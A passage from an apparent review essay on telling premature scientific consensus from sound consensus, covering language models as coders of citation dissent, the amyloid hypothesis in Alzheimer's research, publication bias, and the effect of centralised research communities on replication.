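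To check the model's labels, one of the researchers coded 150 passages by hand. The published precision and recall imply that the model found 41 of the 42 passages he considered critical and wrongly flagged 5 others. This is an excellent result, but the sample contained far more criticism than the network. The model flagged 31 per cent of the sample as critique and only 9 per cent of the network, even though Ding and colleagues describe the sample as uniformly random.

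Criticism is rarer in the network than in the sample, so if the model made errors at the same rates in both, only about half of the 723 critique labels in the network would be correct. This estimate is based on only five false alarms, so the true share could be much higher or lower. The model's labels also agreed only moderately with an established set of labelled citations (kappa about 0.5), though the established labels applied to single sentences and mostly to other subjects.

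Ding and colleagues also tested whether the network helps a model write about the literature. It made no significant difference to the model's answers to 15 questions. When the model summarised how researchers had received ten papers, a second model judged that summaries based on the network contained more information than those based on ordinary text search, but the other four measures did not improve significantly. In a small comparison on six papers, GraphRAG, a more expensive method that first summarises the whole collection, drew on a wider range of sources every time. These tests assess how useful the summaries are and provide little evidence of whether the network measures dissent correctly.

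In *Citing Less Critically*, a study of how models write citations, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested how well models identify citation polarity. Three people labelled 90 sentences from computational linguistics papers as supporting, contrasting or mentioning the cited work. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority label on 73 per cent of the sentences (kappa 0.60) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 per cent (kappa 0.39). Gemini caught 80 per cent of the sentences that people labelled contrasting, but a third of the sentences it labelled contrasting were not.

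Gemini labelled 19 per cent of the human citations in the full set as contrasting, whereas Lamers and colleagues found 0.06 per cent for mathematics and computer science. Much of the gap comes from the definition, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as contrasting even if the new paper merely improved on the cited method. A researcher whose program beats an older one by two points isn't disputing the older paper's claims. Such rates measure dissent only if the codebook separates competition from disagreement.

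Models also have trouble with sentences that concede a point before objecting to it, as polite scientific criticism often does. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found that misreading them was the models' most frequent kind of error. Models sometimes classified a sentence by its first clause and ignored the conclusion after "but", which reversed the author's position.

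Contradictions are harder to find because a reader has to compare separate passages. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models mostly failed to find the contradictions people had identified in full papers on microbes and cancer, though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found some that the human reader had missed. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test also involved contradictions within a single paper, whereas a search for dissent has to find them between papers.

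Some errors arise before the model reads anything. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of research on text generation, a model and human readers checked whether the authors of 90 papers had compared automatic judgements with human ones, and they agreed on 89 per cent of the papers. When asked to list the individual comparisons, the model found about four per paper and people found about fourteen. Most of the comparisons the model missed were in tables that the software had lost when converting the files to text.

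### Why agreement between models can mislead

When independent experts give a text the same label, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they are more likely to share mistakes. Kucuk and colleagues give this warning about their own results.

Suppose that three coders sort papers into "accepts the hypothesis" and "does not", and that each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52 per cent of the papers, and those joint verdicts are almost always right. If instead one paper in ten misleads all three, and they make their remaining errors independently, they agree more often but their joint verdicts are much less reliable:

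| How the coders' errors are related | All three agree | Joint verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 1.5% |
| Half of each coder's errors shared | 73% | 14% |
| All shared | 100% | 20% |

Each coder is equally accurate in all three rows, so high agreement alone is not enough reason to trust the joint verdicts.

It isn't clear how much current models share errors on this kind of task. In Liu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek agreed better with Gemini (0.52) than with the human majority (0.39), as we would expect if the models shared errors, although the two figures come from different samples. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological stance in text that models had written, found no sign of shared errors. Human ratings correlated with the models' median rating at least as well as the models' ratings correlated with each other.

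Shared errors are especially concerning when searching for premature consensus. The leading hypothesis probably appears as fact many times in models' training data, so models may label unclear papers as accepting it. Human experts can have the same bias, as Cook's critics pointed out, but a researcher can recruit experts from opposing camps. Researchers can test a model by rewriting some abstracts to reject the leading hypothesis, leaving the other wording unchanged, and checking whether the model's labels change.

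### What people still have to code

When a study uses models as coders, at least two people who know the field should independently code a sample of the texts without seeing the models' labels. *Framing the Narrative* used three people for 200 texts, and one of them agreed noticeably less with the other two, which nobody would have discovered with a single coder. Researchers should keep this sample separate from the texts they use to improve the models' instructions.

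Because dissent is rare, a simple random sample would contain too few cases to test how well a model finds it. It is more efficient to sample separately from the papers the model flags as dissenting and those it doesn't, then scale each result up to the size of its group.

Suppose a model reads 10,000 papers and flags 300 as dissenting. People read 150 of those and find that 90 do dissent, which suggests about 180 among the 300. They also read 500 of the other 9,700 papers and find five that dissent, which suggests that the model missed about 97. The estimated dissent rate is then 277 in 10,000, or 2.8 per cent, and the model has found about 65 per cent of the dissenting papers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of missed papers, which is based on only five and could plausibly be from about 30 to 225.

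To measure a trend, researchers should use the same model version for every year and, as with any classifier, repeat the human check for each period. Checking three periods would require people to read 1,950 papers, about two thirds of the number of abstracts that Lynas rated by hand.

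## What did the measures find in Alzheimer's research?

For more than twenty years, critics have complained that Alzheimer's research settled too early on one explanation of the disease. Other researchers have tried to check this by sorting papers by their conclusions, tracing which papers build on which, counting the drugs in trials and asking scientists what they think. They found that one hypothesis led the field for decades, though a visible minority of papers disputed it.

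### The amyloid cascade hypothesis

The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques, which are clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta, and tangles, which are twisted fibres of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins argued in *Science* that a build-up of amyloid-beta causes the tangles, the death of nerve cells and eventually dementia. If this amyloid cascade hypothesis is right, a drug that removes amyloid early enough should slow or prevent the disease.

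The amyloid hypothesis had good evidence from the start. Schilder, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *Pathways in the Drug Development for Alzheimer's Disease (1906-2016)*, explain that some families carry mutations that cause both amyloid deposits and a rare, early-onset form of the disease, and that the same deposits occur in the common, late-onset form. Researchers later found that the strongest genetic risk factor for the late-onset form interferes with the clearance of amyloid. The hypothesis also gave drug companies a specific target. Their existing drugs mostly raised levels of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, and only eased symptoms temporarily.

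The critics think this evidence never justified the hypothesis's position. In 2001 one group mocked the field as "The Church of the Holy Amyloid". Granzotto and Sensi (2023), in *Once upon a time, the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, point out that the amount of plaque in a person's brain is a poor guide to their cognition. They estimate that about 60 per cent of people over 85 have abnormal amounts of amyloid but intact cognition. Old people with cognitive impairment also tend to have several kinds of brain damage. Amyloid might therefore be a sign that the brain is failing to clear its waste, or even a protective response.

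Some critics also say that the field shut them out. SP Foundation's *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's cabal thwarted progress* (2019), a repost of an investigation by the news site STAT, describes a scientist whose paper a top journal rejected because nobody else had published such a result. Another was quietly advised to pretend that a grant application was related to amyloid. Investors told several others that they would back only amyloid projects. These accounts come from people who lost out, possibly because their ideas were weak. But if scientists did pretend that their work was related to amyloid, any count of papers would overstate how many of them believed in the amyloid hypothesis.

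Defenders reply that researchers did try the alternatives. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) lists large trials of statins, anti-inflammatory drugs and the diabetes drug semaglutide, none of which showed a clear benefit. Drugs aimed at tau had not succeeded in late-stage trials either.

Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis can also explain why many amyloid drugs failed. Daly, Houot and colleagues (2020), in *Amyloid-β in Alzheimer's Disease*, note that a trial tests the hypothesis only if the patients have Alzheimer's, they receive the right dose early enough, and the drug attacks the harmful form of amyloid in the right way. In Lakatos's terms, these assumptions are the hypothesis's protective belt. Defenders can reasonably blame one of them, rather than the hypothesis, for a failed trial.

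### What papers that cite the founding article conclude

Daly and colleagues made the most direct count, using a sample of articles that cited Hardy and Higgins's paper. They chose this paper because it states the hypothesis more explicitly and had more citations than three other early papers. From about 5,400 citing articles, they randomly selected a tenth (540) and dropped 95 that were not in English, had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, or had never been cited. The remaining 445 articles dated from 1992 to 2019, and about half were reviews.

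Daly gave each article two labels, using categories that Steven Greenberg devised for an earlier citation study. The first label describes how the article cites the 1992 paper. A citation is positive if the authors already accept the hypothesis, negative if they are unconvinced, and neutral if they make no definite claim or want more evidence. The second label describes the article's overall conclusion about the hypothesis in any of its versions, including whether amyloid is a good target for drugs. The team also recorded the results of the 110 original studies that tested the hypothesis.

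| What the team classified | Favourable | Neutral or inconclusive | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the article cites the 1992 paper (445 articles) | 155 (34.8%) | 276 (62.0%) | 14 (3.2%) |
| The article's overall conclusion (445 articles) | 289 (64.9%) | 109 (24.5%) | 47 (10.6%) |
| The result of a test of the hypothesis (110 articles) | 98 (89.1%) | 5 (4.5%) | 7 (6.4%) |

The preprint's abstract gives slightly different percentages: 35.0 for positive citations, 62.7 for neutral ones and 67.4 for favourable conclusions. In the journal abstract, Daly and colleagues give 35, 62 and 65, which agree with the table.

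Only 14 articles criticised the founding paper when they cited it, but 47 reached an unfavourable conclusion, so a study of citation polarity alone would have missed most of the dissent.

A dissent rate of 10.6 per cent of articles is high compared with the other fields in which researchers have counted papers. Only 2.5 per cent of the ulcer papers named bacteria as a possible cause, and fewer than 1 per cent of the climate abstracts in Cook's corpus rejected a human cause. The comparison is rough because Daly looked beyond the abstracts, which can hide dissent. Still, critics of the amyloid hypothesis were much easier to find in print than supporters of a bacterial cause of ulcers had been in the 1940s.

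### Dominance without a herd?

In 2017 the Alzheimer's researcher Simon Lovestone told the *Financial Times* that his field had acted like a herd. Daly and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis did dominate, but they found no herding. Most authors cited the founding paper neutrally, so they don't seem to have deferred to its authority. Articles that favoured the hypothesis did not attract extra citations. The studies that tested the hypothesis mostly supported it, so their authors had good reason to favour it.

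The neutral citations are weak evidence for this conclusion. From the percentages that Daly and colleagues report, 154 of the 289 articles with favourable conclusions about the hypothesis, more than half, cited its founding 1992 paper neutrally. This is unsurprising, since geologists were similarly silent about plate tectonics. The neutral category also combines authors who mention the hypothesis in passing with authors who want more evidence for it, who may have very different opinions of it.

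Among articles that cited the 1992 paper positively, more recent ones tended to cite it nearer the beginning. This was one small sign that some authors increasingly treated the hypothesis as established. The correlation was weak (−0.19), and the team could measure it only in articles with numbered references.

The citation rates are better evidence against a herd, because they show that published critics were being read. Articles with unfavourable conclusions received an average of 13.6 citations a year, compared with 10.1 for neutral ones and 7.9 for favourable ones. Reviews tend to be cited more than original studies, and 34 of the 47 unfavourable articles were reviews. But at the average rates for the two types of article, this would account for less than one citation a year of the 5.7 separating unfavourable from favourable articles.

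Those figures can't show how hard it was to publish papers that attacked the hypothesis. If reviewers held such papers to a higher standard, only the best of them would have appeared, and good papers attract more citations. A field open to dissent and a field where dissent was hard to publish could therefore produce the same pattern.

Daly's figure of 89 per cent favourable tests has a similar problem, because researchers and journals tend to leave negative results unpublished. If only 70 per cent of all tests had supported the hypothesis, favourable results would have had to be 3.5 times as likely as the others to enter the sample for the figure to reach 89 per cent. That would be a strong bias, but nobody knows how strong the actual bias was.

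Many Alzheimer's experiments use mice engineered to develop the disease, and Schilder and colleagues note that most of these mice carry mutations from the rare inherited form. Amyloid causes the animals' illness by design. If removing amyloid helps them, the result supports the amyloid hypothesis in a narrow sense, but it is poor evidence about the common form of the disease in people. Daly and colleagues distinguish repeated support from agreement between different methods, and they left the study of that agreement for later work.

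Daly also classified the articles alone, so we don't know how often another reader would have disagreed. If he had mistaken just 14 critical citations for neutral ones, about one in twenty of the neutral group, the true number of critical citations would be double the published number. He doesn't seem to have favored the hypothesis, as Granzotto and Sensi cite a 2022 article in which he and two co-authors argued for ending human trials of amyloid-lowering drugs. But a second coder was still needed to check his classifications.

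Leaving out 95 articles affects the main result less than it affects the dissent rate. Even if all 95 had opposed the hypothesis, 53.5 per cent of the full 540 would still have favoured it. The dissent rate could have been anywhere from 8.7 per cent, if none of the omitted articles opposed the hypothesis, to 26.3 per cent, if all of them did. Uncited articles are also where one would look for dissent that a field has ignored.

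The most serious limit is that the corpus includes only papers that cite Hardy and Higgins (1992). Researchers who study infection or blood vessels as causes of Alzheimer's may never cite that paper, and neither may those who take the role of amyloid for granted. Daly and colleagues estimate that 35,000 papers deal with amyloid-beta in the disease, more than six times the number that cite the 1992 paper. The dominance share for Alzheimer's research as a whole could therefore be higher or lower than the 64.9 per cent found in this corpus.

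The discussion section also wrongly states that most reviews did not reach a favourable conclusion, an error that favours the authors' reading. The paper's own table shows that 120 of 226 reviews (53.1 per cent) reached one, compared with 77.2 per cent of original studies.

The count is good evidence that the hypothesis was the leading one in this part of the literature and that critics could publish, but much weaker evidence that researchers had reached their conclusions independently. The herding that worried Lovestone would occur when scientists chose what to work on, before anyone wrote a citation.

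### A century of research paths

Schilder and colleagues studied those choices more directly. They collected 43,637 research papers from 1906 to 2016 and divided them into basic research, laboratory tests of treatments, and clinical research. They then traced the main path, which consists of the citation links that lie on the most routes from the oldest papers to the newest.

In basic research, the main citation path went through work on acetylcholine in the early 1980s and then turned to amyloid. Laboratory tests of treatments moved toward amyloid more slowly. After 2003, their main path consisted of papers on drugs that acted on acetylcholine and could also stop amyloid from clumping or reduce another kind of chemical damage. The main path in clinical research stayed mostly with acetylcholine drugs and included only one paper on a drug aimed at amyloid.

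After 2000 the overall path branched out to include metals and changes in metabolism, then converged on amyloid again around 2011. In a separate analysis of the words in titles, however, amyloid became less central to basic research between 2011 and 2016, while tau became more central.

Schilder and colleagues warn of lock-in, where a narrow range of ideas in basic research leaves drug developers with few options later. They think the engineered mice probably made this worse. Once laboratories had mice that modelled the amyloid hypothesis, amyloid treatments became easier to test than any others.

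This is useful evidence about where attention went, but it does not show what researchers believed. Papers that attack the amyloid hypothesis sit on the amyloid path alongside papers that support it. The method also exaggerates concentration, because it discards weaker links by design, and the team chose some cut-offs to make the maps readable. The team also excluded reviews, letters and comments. That was reasonable for tracing discoveries, but reviews contained most of the dissent in Daly's sample.

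### The share of drugs in trials

Trials show where companies and funders have put their money. *The Clinical Trials Landscape for Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2025 overview, found that anti-amyloid treatments were the largest class in the history of Alzheimer's drug trials, about 50% larger than drugs that enhance acetylcholine. A 2020 review, *Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease*, reported that the number of anti-amyloid trials had fallen in 2019 and suggested that this might be a turning point.

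The annual count led by Jeffrey Cummings shows the field has since become much less concentrated. According to UNLV's *Alzheimer's drug development pipeline shows impressive growth and diversity* (2026), researchers are testing 158 drugs in 192 trials. Amyloid is the target of 18 per cent of this pipeline, the same share as in 2024. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline is growing* (2026) puts the share at about 20 per cent, down from 33 per cent in an earlier count. Over the same period, the share of drugs aimed at inflammation and the immune system rose from 6 to 18 per cent.

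Companies have not abandoned amyloid, though. Amyloid drugs stayed at 18 per cent of the pipeline while it grew from 127 drugs in 2024 to 158 in 2026, so their number rose from about 23 to about 28. If newcomers work on something else, the leading hypothesis's share of a field can shrink even though all its supporters stay.

A count of drugs also gives a small safety study the same weight as a trial of more than a thousand people. Shares of participants or funding would better show how much effort each hypothesis receives, and amyloid's share might well be larger by those measures.

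The hypothesis can also shape trials of drugs that do not target amyloid. Cummings (2025), in *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline*, reports that biological markers play an important part in deciding who may join a trial. Granzotto and Sensi describe an influential research framework that defines the disease by such markers, and amyloid is the first of them. If a trial of an anti-inflammatory drug admits only people whose scans show amyloid, it still appears under inflammation in the pipeline count.

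### What researchers said when asked

*A Proposal to Make Biomedical Research into Alzheimer's Disease More Democratic* (Daly, Houot and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of researchers that the Alzheimer's Association helped to promote. Only 22 per cent of the 173 who took part favoured the amyloid hypothesis, compared with the 64.9 per cent of articles that did.

Timing could explain part of the gap, since the articles go back to 1992, while the survey took place after many amyloid drugs had failed. The survey also relied on volunteers, and researchers with a grievance against the leading hypothesis may have been more willing to respond. The team tried to run a similar survey in 2021 but could not recruit enough people.

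The gap could also be real. Miller distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it, and a scientist can build experiments on the amyloid hypothesis while privately doubting it. If many did so, the literature made the field look more convinced than it was. Researchers could help settle this by surveying a random sample of authors from Daly's corpus and comparing what they wrote with what they thought.

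### The antibodies

Since Daly and colleagues made their count, regulators have approved the first drugs based on the hypothesis, which are antibodies that bind to amyloid and help the immune system clear it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave aducanumab accelerated approval in 2021, although only one of its two main trials had shown a benefit. *Targeting Amyloid-β Proteins as Potential Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutics* lists it as discontinued in November 2024. Lecanemab and donanemab did better, and both now have full FDA approval. European regulators cleared donanemab after first deciding against it, according to a headline in BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Alzheimer's disease*.

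The accelerated approvals don't independently support the hypothesis. Granzotto and Sensi note that the FDA approved aducanumab and lecanemab mainly because they removed plaques. That makes sense only if removing plaques is likely to help patients, which the trials were supposed to test. The full approvals are more informative because the drugs also had to show an effect on patients' symptoms.

The trials measured that effect with the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday functioning. Over 18 months, lecanemab slowed decline by 27 per cent and donanemab by 29 per cent, according to Bernath and colleagues. These are differences of 0.45 and 0.67 points. In the lecanemab trial, people on placebo got worse by about 1.7 points and people on the drug by about 1.2.

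*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. After 18 months, treated patients did better than those on placebo by 0.11 standard deviations on a test of cognition and 0.12 on the dementia scale. Nonino and colleagues call these effects trivial. They conclude that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients meaningfully and that researchers should turn to other mechanisms. They also warn that side effects may have shown some participants that they were on the drug, which could have influenced the results. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* reports brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people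 on the antibodies and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the pooling. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Bernath and colleagues argue that these trials diluted the benefits of the two successful drugs. Some of the older antibodies mainly attacked single molecules of amyloid-beta and did not clear plaques, so their failure is weak evidence about whether clearing plaques works.

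This objection is a good reason not to judge lecanemab or donanemab by the average, but it is a weaker defense of the amyloid hypothesis. Bernath and colleagues themselves classify four of the seven antibodies as able to remove plaques or prevent them from forming. Nine of the 17 trials tested those four, and seven of the nine tested aducanumab or gantenerumab, whose results were mixed or negative. Defenders can answer that drugs differ in how much plaque they remove. A fairer test of the hypothesis would compare how much amyloid each drug removed with how much it slowed decline.

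The two sides also disagree about the drugs' long-term effects. Granzotto and Sensi say the treated and untreated groups drew apart in the first 36 weeks and then declined in parallel. If the drugs were changing the course of the disease, the gap should have kept growing. *Bridging the gaps in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, reports that patients who stayed on lecanemab for three or four years continued to decline more slowly than expected. But these patients knew they were taking the drug, and the study no longer had a placebo group.

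### Do the trials vindicate either side?

The new evidence does not strongly favor either reading of the counts. The drugs' small benefit fits the view that amyloid contributes to the disease, which suggests that the researchers who kept working on it were not wasting their time. It also fits the view that amyloid is one of several causes and that the field gave it too much attention. Bernath and colleagues defend the drugs but also think that several processes drive the disease, and they want to combine amyloid treatments with others.

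The best remaining defense of the amyloid hypothesis is that patients received the drugs too late. Trials of donanemab and lecanemab in people who have amyloid in their brains but no symptoms should test this, and both are due to finish in 2027. An earlier trial of this kind failed after four and a half years, but it used solanezumab, one of the antibodies that Bernath and colleagues say do not clear plaques. If drugs that clear plaques also fail in people without symptoms, it will be hard to blame the failure on anything other than the hypothesis.

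Whether the field agreed too early depends on the evidence researchers had in the 1990s and 2000s, so even a decisive result would not answer the question. They had strong genetic evidence about the rare inherited form of the disease but much weaker evidence about the common form. It is also doubtful that they had reached a consensus. Only about two thirds of the papers citing the hypothesis's founding text support the hypothesis and a tenth oppose it, which makes it dominant but not settled. The critics have a stronger case when they complain about how the field divided its effort.

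The latest evidence on that point comes from a mid-stage trial of diranersen, a drug aimed at tau. Volpe (2026) reports the interim results in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*. After 96 weeks, patients on one dose had declined 38 per cent less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. Even if larger trials confirmed this result, it would not refute the amyloid hypothesis, in which amyloid sets off the damage done by tau. Blocking tau should help whether or not amyloid sets it off. Critics could argue that more work on tau would have helped patients sooner, but they would also have to show that researchers could have made such a drug earlier.

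## How can a premature consensus be told from a sound one?

A count of papers alone cannot distinguish a premature consensus from a sound one, because both have a dominant hypothesis and few dissenters. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* calls it a "reign of error" when a field adopts an invalid finding as received wisdom, and the "ideal" when it adopts a valid one.

Bayes' rule shows how little the usual pattern reveals. Suppose that one dominant hypothesis in ten is premature, and that high dominance with little dissent appears in 90 per cent of premature cases and 80 per cent of sound ones. Suppose also that some other sign appears in 60 per cent of premature cases and 15 per cent of sound ones. All these figures are invented for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. Among 1,000 dominant hypotheses, they would give:

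| What researchers observe | Premature cases that show it (of 100) | Sound cases that show it (of 900) | Chance that a case showing it is premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dominance and little dissent | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| The other sign | 60 | 135 | 31% |

How strongly a sign indicates a premature consensus depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in premature cases than in sound ones. The usual pattern has a ratio of 1.125, so seeing it raises the probability of a premature consensus only from 10 to 11 per cent. The other sign has a ratio of 4 and raises the probability from 10 to 31 per cent, although it is absent in four out of ten premature cases.

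Two independent signs with a ratio of 4 would together raise the probability to 64 per cent. But signs taken from the same literature are seldom independent. A field that one group dominates will probably also cite that group's papers most, so finding both signs raises the probability less than it would if they were independent.

### Contrary results that nobody cites

One possible way to tell a premature consensus from a sound one is to look at how the field treats results that count against its belief. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced through the medical literature the claim that beta-amyloid, the protein in Alzheimer's plaques, is also produced in the muscle fibres of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis, and injures those fibres. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them that addressed it,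 and labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical.

The evidence for the claim was weak. Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported experiments that supported it. These papers did not report how many muscle fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish beta-amyloid from the larger protein it is cut from. Six other papers reported data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers.

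The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six contrary papers received about two each. Nobody published a refutation of the contrary data.

Meanwhile, the claim spread through papers that had no data on it. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 95 per cent of them passed through four review articles by the same research group. Some statements became more confident as they spread. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations given for some version of this statement, nine led to papers that did not mention the order of events.

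A simple dissent rate would not have revealed this. Of the 675 citations, 21 (3.1 per cent) were critical, which is close to the 2.4 per cent that Catalini and colleagues found in ordinary immunology papers, though the two studies defined criticism differently. Greenberg found the imbalance because he read the papers and knew which contained experiments and what the results were.

He then simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary work available at the time. In this network, five of the six neglected papers became authorities, according to an algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages. This suggests that selective citation was enough to produce the lopsided result. It does not show that the claim is false, and Greenberg says clearly that he studied belief, not truth. Researchers were still debating the order of events six years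 later, when Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, argued that inflammation comes before degeneration.

The main weakness is that Greenberg did not compare this claim with a sound one. Authors may also neglect contrary results about well-founded claims, since a failure to find something gives later researchers little to build on. Greenberg thinks that many beliefs that spread by repetition rest on good data. His 94 per cent is alarming only if the figure for sound claims is usually much lower.

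### Contrary results that nobody publishes

Greenberg could find the contrary papers because they had been published. Researchers often don't publish negative results, and then even a reader who cites everything in print fairly will be misled.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how a claim comes to be accepted as fact. Researchers test the claim repeatedly. If it is false, each test supports it with probability α (a false positive), and if it is true, each test fails to support it with probability β (a false negative). Journals eventually publish every positive result but only a fraction of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each publication, without allowing for the unpublished results. The process stops when belief rises above an upper threshold, where the community accepts the claim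 as fact, or falls below a lower one, where the community rejects it.

In one of their examples, the claim is false, α is 0.2, β is 0.4, and one negative result in ten gets published. Readers initially give the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A positive result is three times as likely if the claim is true (0.6 against 0.2), so it triples the odds. A negative result is half as likely if the claim is true (0.4 against 0.8), so it halves them.

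Suppose researchers test a false claim in 25 experiments and get the average outcome, 5 positive results and 20 negative. All the positive results appear in print, but only two of the negative ones do. Readers multiply their odds by 3⁵ and divide by 2², a net factor of about 61, and end with odds of 6.75 to 1 in favour of the claim.

| What readers use | Positive results | Negative results | Belief in the false claim |
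|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 experiments | 5 | 20 | about 1 in 39,000 |
| The seven published papers, taken at face value | 5 | 2 | 87% |
| The same seven papers, corrected for the known bias | 5 | 2 | 2% |

The last row assumes the reader knows that only a tenth of negative results are published. In that case, 94 per cent of published tests would be positive if the claim were true, and 71 per cent if it were false. Another positive paper is therefore only weak evidence for the claim, while a negative paper is strong evidence against it.

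Demanding more evidence doesn't solve the problem. Seven more papers with the same mix would raise the uncorrected belief to 99.8 per cent, because the average published result supports the false claim. With these error rates, belief in a false claim falls, on average, only if more than about 40 per cent of negative results are published. When Nissen and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate to 5 per cent and set a strict standard of proof, the required share was about 20 per cent.

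The actual publication rate for negative results can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. It found that 37 of the 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials were published as negative. The investigators presented another five of the negative trials as positive.

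Study registers offer a better sign than any count of published papers, because they show which studies were never published. Most laboratory research has no register, but researchers can still compare the share of positive results with the share their tests should produce. If tests miss a real effect 40 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent of them should come out positive even when the claim is true. If 94 per cent of published results are positive, some negative results are probably missing. That would be good evidence of publication bias, but the claim could still be true.

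Publication bias may also weaken as a claim becomes established, because a failure to confirm something everybody believes is surprising and so easier to publish. In evolutionary ecology, the first papers on body symmetry all linked it strongly to attractiveness or mating success, but a growing share of later papers found no link. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect to their model, the simulated community accepted false claims much less often.

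The model is meant for small facts, which a community settles with one or two dozen studies. It is not meant for claims such as the human cause of global warming or the link between smoking and cancer, which rest on huge amounts of research and have survived well-funded opponents. A field's leading hypothesis usually falls between the two. The model also treats each claim as separate from the rest, but a false claim tends to conflict with other findings, which can force a field to re-examine it.

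### Groups that confirm their own results

Publication bias would affect a claim with ten supporting papers as well as a claim with one, so agreement among papers may not be evidence that the claim is true. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked whether it is, using evidence from outside the published literature, in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*.

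They took 51,292 published claims from a database, each saying that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene, and compared them with results from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds and recorded how the cells' genes responded. A claim counted as replicated if the LINCS L1000 results went in the same direction, which would happen by chance about half the time. Overall, 55.6 per cent of the claims replicated, compared with 60.4 per cent for effects that were consistent across cell types, doses and durations.

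Claims with more agreement behind them replicated more often. Among the consistent effects, claims with little support, nearly all of them from a single paper, replicated 19 per cent more often than chance would predict. Claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 per cent more often than chance.

Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims that several papers had examined and measured how far a few authors dominated the work on each. Their measure was the Gini index of the number of papers each investigator had written on the claim. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralised. If one of the least centralised claims had a 75 per cent chance of replicating, or odds of 3 to 1, one of the most centralised would have odds of 1.08 to 1, a chance of 52 per cent.

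A widely supported claim from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. This may be partly because researchers rarely contradict themselves. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for pairs that did not. Centralised communities also tended to reuse the same methods and cite the same earlier work.

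This fits both Greenberg's case, in which one laboratory had produced all four influential supportive papers, and Miller's condition of social diversity. It is probably the best evidence for any of the candidate signs, because the robots could not be biased by a stake in the outcome or by published findings.

The result is still an association. Close-knit groups may choose questions that are harder to replicate, although Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions. They also acknowledge that the robots' data contain errors. Even a perfect replication doesn't prove a claim true. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* reports a mathematical model in which a result can survive repeated confirmation without the community converging on the truth. A claim about one drug and one gene is also far smaller than a hypothesis that organises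 a whole field, such as the amyloid hypothesis, which no quick robotic experiment could test.

### Outsiders who stay away

A field that reached consensus too early should have few people with different ideas. People who never enter the field are hard to count, but they may enter once an obstacle is gone. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for such people after leading scientists died. The title refers to Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

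"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. It defines these subfields using a PubMed algorithm that groups papers by keywords and by the words in their titles and abstracts. It then compares each subfield with similar ones whose leading scientist survived. If papers by outsiders increase more after the death than they do over the same years in the matched subfields, the death is the likely cause.

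After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, and people who had never worked with the scientist published more. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues put that increase at 8.6 per cent on average, or about four extra papers a year in a subfield where such people had been publishing 50. Most of the new work came from entrants from other fields rather than the dead scientist's established rivals. The entrants drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

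Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter these outsiders. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. After a star's death, however, fewer outsiders entered when the star's former collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication. There are signs that tight-knit fields were also harder to enter. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

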